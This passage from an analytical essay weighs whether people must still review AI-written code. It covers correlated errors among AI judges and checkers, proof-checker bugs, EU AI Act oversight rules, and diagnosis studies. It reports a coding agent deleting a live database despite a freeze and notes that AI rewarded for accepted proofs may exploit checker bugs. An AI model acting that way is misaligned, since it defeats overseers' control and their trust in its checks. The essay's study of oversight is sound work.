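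However, this argument applies only to reviewing every change. Suppose the company can identify the tenth of changes that contains half of the AI's misses. At a 0.5% miss rate, reviewing only those changes would take about 475 hours and catch 1.5 flaws on average, or about 320 hours per catch instead of 1,580. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) recommends roughly this approach, in which people keep reviewing code but concentrate on places where automated checks break down or where someone must weigh maintainability. It works only if the company can predict where the AI is likely to fail, and unfamiliar kinds of errors may appear elsewhere.

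The right amount of review also depends on the stakes. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can reasonably skip a check that is more trouble than any bug would be. For a company like StrongDM, much of the damage from a missed flaw would fall on its customers. As the Stanford article points out, standard software contracts disclaim most liability for such losses, so a vendor could find human review too expensive even when its customers would have paid for it.

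## The case for independent checks that need not be human

If an AI checker tends to overlook the flaws its maker produces, a company needs another check that misses different ones, but that check doesn't have to be a person. Ghanem treats this as the most serious objection to the usual case for human oversight and concedes much of it. Other AI models, fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs can all provide independent checks for the kinds of flaw they cover.

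Checks run by separate organisations are not necessarily independent. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. Panels of models from different companies may share errors too. Fixed-rule tools are a better test of the claim that independent checks need not be human, because they don't learn from examples.

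### How fixed-rule tools find errors

A type checker examines a program before it runs. Every value has a type, such as "phone number" or "email address", and the checker confirms that each operation receives the types it accepts. If the password-reset code passes an email address to a function that takes a phone number, the checker rejects it every time, even if the code looks ordinary. But a customer's old and new phone numbers have the same type, so code that texts the wrong one will pass.

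A memory sanitiser detects illegal memory access by adding a small check wherever the program reads or writes memory. It checks only code that runs, so testers often combine it with a fuzzer, which keeps altering its random inputs to reach new parts of the program. The fuzzer's result depends on whether the program fails, not on learned judgement. Neither tool is likely to detect a flaw that breaks no memory rule and causes no crash, such as sending private data to the wrong person.

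A proof checker can cover every possible input, including ones nobody tried. Someone writes the desired property as a mathematical statement and supplies a proof that the program always has it. The checker then confirms that each step follows from fixed rules of logic. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof of this kind. According to Ghanem, the seL4 team stated that the guarantee depends on the specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system.

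Ghanem concludes that fixed-rule tools are weak in coverage, not independence. This is right about how the tools work, but poor coverage can still produce correlated errors. Suppose the tools catch 600 of 1,000 flaws, and the other 400 are flaws only because they aren't what the company wanted. The AI checker misses 50 of the 1,000. If its misses are spread evenly, the tools catch 30 of them and 20 get past both checks.

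The AI checker's misses are unlikely to be spread evenly between flaws the tools cover and flaws they don't, though. In Zietsman's tests, Claude caught every textbook bug but had more trouble with the conventions of particular fields. If the AI checker misses 10 flaws that the tools cover and 40 that they don't, the tools catch only the 10, and the other 40 escape both checks. The correlation between the AI's errors and the tools' errors is then about 0.19, even though the tools share none of the AI's training.

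### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians have taken fixed-rule checking further than most programmers. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

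*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean. No person needs to read those lines to know that the steps are valid, because a much smaller program, Lean's kernel, checks them and rejects any step that doesn't follow, whichever AI model wrote it.

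The work exposed errors in the published proofs, most of them minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 deviations from the published record that were more notable. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof of that step was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. People had written the original proofs, and a formal check found mistakes that reviewers and later readers had left uncorrected.

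The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this point explicitly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

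Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, but no one could prove it, so the mistake would be found. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November 2026 that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still provable, so someone has to examine the definitions.

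Such mismatches occur. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the two don't correspond. A valid formal proof of the right statement establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that a different written argument is sound. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on it.

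### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs, which each let the proof through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Fixed-rule tools can therefore share a lineage, much as AI models do.

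Experts disagree about how much a second proof checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura thinks a second checker is worthwhile because the false proof needed one bug in Lean and another in Nanoda, a second checker. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so anyone using an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have been protected.

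An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find such bugs more often than a mathematician who makes honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them.

Lean's developers responded with more machine checks. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The developers then used AI to translate the new kernel into another programming language, so that a fault in one compiler would be unlikely to affect both versions. This is good support for the view that independent checks needn't come from people, although a person directed the work.

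### A different checker, and something to check against

Most software has no formal statement to prove, and an AI checker often sees little besides the code. Zietsman argues that a useful checker must make different mistakes from the maker and must also have an external reference, meaning an account of what the code should do that didn't come from the code. Switching to another company's model helps only with the first condition.

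Zietsman prefers to use executable scenarios as the reference. Each scenario gives a starting situation and the result the program must produce. For a list of ten items shown five to a page, one scenario requires the second page to contain items 6 to 10. A computer runs the scenarios and reports which fail.

The scenarios caught all fifteen bugs in Zietsman's three experiments, including the medical coding error that all four AI tools had missed. They also don't depend on stray clues in the code. Amazon Q caught one bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that happened to hint at it. But as Zietsman acknowledges, whoever wrote the scenarios already knew where the bugs were, so the experiments don't show that a team without that knowledge would have thought to write them.

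Zietsman also sorts defects by whether a specification could catch them, and recommends a different remedy for each kind.

| Kind of defect | Example | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario could catch it, but nobody wrote one | An untested boundary case | More complete scenarios |
| Covering every case would cost too much | Many settings that interact | Automatically generated tests, and AI reviewers that really differ from the maker |
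| It appears only in the running system | Two processes that interfere with each other's timing | Monitoring while the software is in use |
| It concerns the structure of the code | A half-finished change of design | Automatic design rules, then AI review |
| The specification is wrong | A feature that doesn't do what users need | Testing with users and watching how they use it |

This scheme doesn't include routine human code review. People decide what to do about an AI reviewer's comments on structure, and they find out from users whether the specification was right. The hard-to-maintain code that worries Horthy would fall in the fourth row. Zietsman admits that this category is the least well supported and that nobody has tested the scheme on a real collection of defects.

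A reference is external only if it comes from somewhere other than the maker. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI turned work requests into scenarios in under five minutes, often saving a full day of work per feature. If the same model then writes the code, it may misread the request the same way both times, and the code will then pass the scenarios. A person would still have to check the scenarios against the original need, although they would have a shorter document to review.

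### Three jobs that Ghanem leaves to people

Ghanem concludes that three functions remain for people once machines have taken over the checks they can do well.

Every automatic check compares an output with a stated property, and someone must specify that property. Whoever the system is meant to serve should judge whether it is the right one. Ghanem claims that this person is entitled to decide, without assuming that they are always right.

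Someone must also be responsible for the result. Ghanem notes that giving this responsibility to a person or an organisation is a legal choice, and a country could choose differently.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted the data behind several AI models may have compromised every check that relies on them. A simple monitor with fixed rules could trigger the stop, but a person has to set its limits and decide whether to trust it.

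Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, making it easier to undo changes and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. None of these fixed barriers involves a person reading more of the agent's work. The vendor's chief executive answered publicly for the incident.

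### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

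- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This is close to Ghanem's power to stop the system but goes further, because detecting anomalies is a form of error detection. The law doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone's face at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for some police, migration, border-control and asylum uses.

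These requirements don't apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. That regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 14 is in Chapter III, Section 2, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets that section's start date by type of system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Writing ordinary business software isn't a listed use, so the Act won't determine whether a person has to review most code.

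### Moving human judgement earlier

People can also use their judgement before there is any code to review. Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that software teams have long used code review for the wrong problems. Laycock was replying to *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), in which Houck worries that automating review would deprive teams of its other benefits, such as shared knowledge, joint ownership of the code and training for junior engineers.

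Laycock agrees that these are valuable but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to pursue them. Engineers should compare designs before building one, and junior engineers learn more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading the result afterwards. Automatic tools should handle formatting, known security problems and anything else that a fixed rule can test. Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as a major change of architecture, a change that crosses a sensitive security boundary, or one the team isn't confident about.

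This argument is strong for errors in the specification. A team that discusses password resets before any code exists can decide how to handle recently changed phone numbers and turn that decision into a scenario. But some gaps become obvious only when someone sees the finished feature. An early discussion also can't catch a mistake the AI later makes when implementing a sound design. For those errors, Laycock relies on automated checks and on the team's ability to tell which changes are risky.

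### Whether an AI could question the specification

AI systems can already notice some errors in specifications, so the need to catch such errors does not guarantee human review a permanent role. Gemini recognised the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's test although nobody had given it the aviation rule. A model could also point out that the password-reset request doesn't cover what should happen if the phone number changed the day before, since this is a well-known kind of fraud.

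AI can also compare a formal statement with its source. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's computer-checked proof with the papers behind it. One agent listed the differences, and another checked that list against both the code and the papers. The agents found that some intermediate results were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions, but none of the differences established a mathematical error. AI can therefore at least begin much of the work of judging what a proof checker leaves unsettled.

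Asher's agents had the papers to compare against, but many specifications have no such source. An AI can learn an unrecorded fact, such as the details of last month's fraud case, only by asking someone, who may not realise the fact is relevant.

Deciding how to handle a problem is different from noticing it. Suppose the AI asks about recently changed phone numbers, and the product's owner replies that the company must not text them. The owner's authority was essential, because the company might reasonably have accepted the risk, and then texting those numbers would not have been an error. But the owner's decision doesn't add to the human's conditional catch rate, because the AI hadn't missed the problem.

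An owner could therefore perform all three of Ghanem's functions without ever reading the code, by answering the AI's questions, taking responsibility for the product and being able to shut it down. Whether more errors would then reach customers depends on how many the owner would have spotted unprompted. Neither Ghanem nor Zietsman measured this.

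## Whether AI checkers share the errors of the AI they check

An AI checker adds little if it misses the same flaws that the AI it checks tends to produce. Ghanem notes that nobody has measured this overlap directly for AI systems that build, defend and attack the same software. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which several programmers or models attempt the same task and researchers count how often they fail together.

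### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the missile-interceptor program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

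The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. However, they tended to fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They had programs written by 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. More than half of those 48 never failed on the million inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs that failed at all make 210 pairs, and 121 of these pairs failed on exactly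 the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs about four times as often. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more independent than students, because the expected number of shared failures depends on how many programs there are and how often each one fails. Among the agents' Pascal programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with about 3 expected under independence.

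Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from about 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting works well against a program like that because the other two in its group outvote it. But when two of the three share a flaw, their wrong answer becomes the group's answer, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

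*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then had groups of the remaining programs vote. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 91% for five. Groups of five achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought, and groups of three achieved 43%. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

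Counting shared failures can understate how often the programs make the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most shared one mistake: they relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged.

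These experiments can't separate the effect of shared training from the effect of some inputs being harder than others. Their calculations of how often independent failures would coincide treat every input as equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty alone makes programs fail together. The 1986 students' programs also failed together, although the students had no AI model in common.

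### Models that give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares how often more than 350 models choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

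Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because many questions have one wrong option that is especially tempting, including to people. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Goel and colleagues devised a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

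(actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is about 0.42, where 0 means the models are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

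Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite with code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that weak models share. For one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models never made that mistake. However, the sample included only a few strong models, so it is weak evidence on whether the best models share the errors they still make. Programs from the same strong model still failed together.

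### AI judges and their own mistakes

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own output too highly. Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise and favour their own writing. A judge can also favour its own mistakes without recognising the writing as its own. If it has no answer key, it has to compare each answer with the one it would have given, so it will pass a wrong answer that matches.

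*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A company that uses an older model to check a newer one should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

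Using a judge from another company doesn't fully prevent shared errors from affecting the marks. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models. One large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). The judges also favored models from other companies that shared their mistakes. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be lower for the largest judges.

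### Nine judges worth about two votes

If one AI judge is unreliable, a company might ask several and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer.

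Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391. The formula for the number of equivalent independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Extra judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and on RewardBench, in which judges pick the better of two AI responses. The column below for independent judges comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others.

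| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Nine independent judges | Effective votes, AI | Effective votes, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 | not measured |

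The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tasks and about the same on the other. A company can't always use the best judge instead, because it needs correct answers to find out which judge is best.

In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than that rate would suggest.

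Disagreement among the judges was more useful for finding errors, since at least one judge dissented on 251 of the 280 pairs the majority got wrong. Sending every split decision to a perfect reviewer would correct 90% of the panel's mistakes, but the reviewer would have to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs.

Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The three most similar pairs were all judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

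The human panels, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, look about twice as independent as the AI panel, but this comparison is weak. Kohli didn't track individual annotators. The estimate comes from drawing ten human labels at random for each item, which treats people as interchangeable. Colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes.

The human majority's answer was treated as the right answer. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading became the right answer, and any AI judge that read it correctly was marked wrong. The errors that people share most widely therefore can't appear in the human figure. Some of the AI judges' shared "errors" may also be differences of convention. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction". But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity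 isn't the whole explanation.

A panel with the same low independence can still be reliable. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 AI judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether a product description supported a claim such as "colour: silver". The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each individual judge, and an expert who examined 100 of its unanimous verdicts overturned none.

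An audit of 100 verdicts can't rule out an error rate of about 3%, and these verdicts had also matched the label assigned by the data-generating program, so they were more likely to be right than verdicts that were only unanimous. Still, the result is far from Kohli's 9.1%. The task was probably easier, since the description often states the answer. A company can use the number of effective votes to work out how much voting reduces random error, but to work out how often a unanimous panel is wrong, it also needs to know how accurate the judges are.

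### How much diversity is worth

Gorbett and colleagues tried to separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. Much of the analysis used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

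The joint-miss formula explains why the gain was so small. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the first comparison using only the three families that had more than one model. Even if their errors had been unrelated, both models would have accepted about 5% of the false claims, because each was wrong so often. Correlated errors added 4.9 percentage points when the models came from the same family and 3.8 when they came from different families. Using different families reduced only this added portion. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

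Using probes to read the models' internal activity had a larger effect, lowering false agreement from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1%. This was only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Accuracy mattered so much here partly because the models were often wrong. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of 1,000 flaws. At a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 20 flaws, compared with 2.5 if their errors were unrelated. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut the 20 to about 15, a much larger proportional gain than Gorbett and colleagues found. Halving both miss rates while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would cut it to about 9. As checkers improve, correlation accounts for a larger share of the flaws both miss, although the total falls.

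### Why shared errors are hard to see

Agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly got around this by asking models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing the right answer.

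Looking for contradictions in the models' verdicts doesn't work when the models are consistently wrong. If both accept the statement that one number is larger than another and reject the statement that it is smaller, their verdicts are consistent even when the number is actually smaller. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see the mistake, but no analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal it, because the same verdicts would be correct if the number were larger.

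Consistent errors were common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreement in written answers and between 5% and 77% for the probes, depending on the dataset.

In the password-reset example, the maker and the AI checker might both treat the latest phone number on file as always safe to use. Only outside evidence, such as a customer complaint or a fraud report, could then reveal the mistake. A company that uses one AI checker to estimate another's miss rate will count their shared errors as correct verdicts, so its estimate will be too low.

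Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from the models' internal activity, which false claims both models had accepted. Among the 10% of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. A reviewer could use a classifier like this to choose which claims to check. But it needed correct labels for training and worked much less well on unfamiliar datasets. A company that rents a closed model also usually can't see the internal activity the classifier relies on.

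### Adding a reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to everyday AI review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, divided equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. Claude and three models from other companies then reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

One comparison combined a review by Claude in a new session with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Neither model saw the original request. Their results on the 150 errors were:

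| | GPT-5.4 caught it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude caught it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those that Claude missed. The correlation between the two models' misses works out to about 0.31, so they missed some of the same errors but far from all. Together they caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%.

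The benefit may not have come from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in that comparison. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 52% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 57%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than Claude did when it reviewed its own work. Giving Claude a new session made no significant difference either.

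Song acknowledges problems with the data. The number of errors Claude caught varied from 29 to 56 between runs, and the comparison used the best run. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. A reviewer could also get credit under the automatic scoring for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

The test is also limited because Claude planted the errors on request, according to Song's logs, rather than making them unknowingly. It may therefore understate the blind spots Claude has when checking its own work. The two models together missed 65 errors, but no person took part, so the test doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have caught them.

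### Applying these results to current checkers

The error rates in these studies probably don't apply to today's best checkers. Kohli's judges erred about a third of the time on the main task, and most of the models that Gorbett and colleagues or Nogueira and colleagues tested were small or old even when the studies appeared. Song used stronger models, as did Ron and colleagues, but those are also behind the current best.

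The error correlations may be a better guide because they varied less. On Kohli's four tasks, they stayed between 0.33 and 0.44 while the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. Scarinci and colleagues found 0.36 on a different task, and Song's figures imply 0.31 for one pair of reviewers. If two current checkers each missed 1% of flaws and had an error correlation of 0.35, the second would catch about 64% of the flaws the first missed. Shared errors at that level would be a real weakness, but a second AI checker would still be very useful. To improve on the two checkers, a human reviewer would have to catch some of the remaining 36%.

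The correlation could be lower in code review. Kohli's judges chose from a few labels, while a code reviewer has to search for flaws and can miss one partly by chance. In Song's test, Claude did two separate reviews, and only about half of the errors it found appeared in both. Many current checkers can also run the code, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

The correlation could also be higher, because Kohli's judges labelled fixed items, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Running the code doesn't always expose a shared misunderstanding either. Ron and colleagues' coding agents could check their programs against 15 worked examples, and all 48 programs passed another 200 tests. Many still used the wrong circle, which went undetected because the examples and tests didn't include a case where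 the choice of circle mattered.

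## Whether people catch the errors that AI misses

People and AI systems often make different errors. People get right a sizeable share of the items that a model gets wrong, which is fairly encouraging for human review. A separate question is whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. The evidence for complementarity is mostly discouraging.

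Much of this evidence comes from medical diagnosis, which offers many cases with a known answer that doctors and models can attempt separately.

### Physicians and models on the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. Physicians had entered 40,762 responses to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same information and ranked their five most likely diagnoses.

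Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and groups of five physicians had listed it 55% to 65% of the time. These are catch rates if a "catch" means naming the right disease without having seen the model's answer.

The physicians' errors still overlapped with the models'. An individual physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if their errors had been unrelated to a model's, they would have caught 51% of its misses. They caught fewer, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the physicians, who could stop after one diagnosis while the models gave five.

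Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists by a fixed rule. Each diagnosis got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They multiplied each score by a weight based on how accurate that model, or physicians in general, had been on other cases, then added up the weighted scores for each diagnosis. Suppose a model lists pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism, in that order, and a physician lists only pulmonary embolism. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism scores 1⅓ and moves ahead of pneumonia, which scores 1.

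If the model had left pulmonary embolism off its list and had the larger weight, pneumonia would have stayed at the top of the combined list. The physician's diagnosis would still have come second, where a doctor could consider it.

One physician and one model did better together than either alone, and adding a physician improved even the combined list of all five models. Combining lists works because right answers tend to match, while wrong ones are spread over thousands of possible diseases. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to rank the same disease first.

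The physicians and the models judged cases separately and a formula combined their judgements, so, unlike in most workplaces, nobody had to decide whether to trust a model. Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper bound for real clinics, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, straightforward ones. All five models are now old, and adding a physician helped the best of them least.

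### Forty rare diseases

Physicians added much less in a study of a stronger model. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42 orthopaedic physicians. The model's main diagnosis was correct in 36 cases (90%). Working alone, the 15 senior physicians averaged 59% correct and the 27 intermediate physicians averaged 42%.

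Li and colleagues counted a group of physicians as having solved a case if more than half of its members were right. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, the cases divided as follows:

| Who solved the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups of physicians and the model | 16 |
| The senior physicians and the model | 7 |
| The model only | 13 |
| Physicians only | 0 |
| Nobody | 4 |

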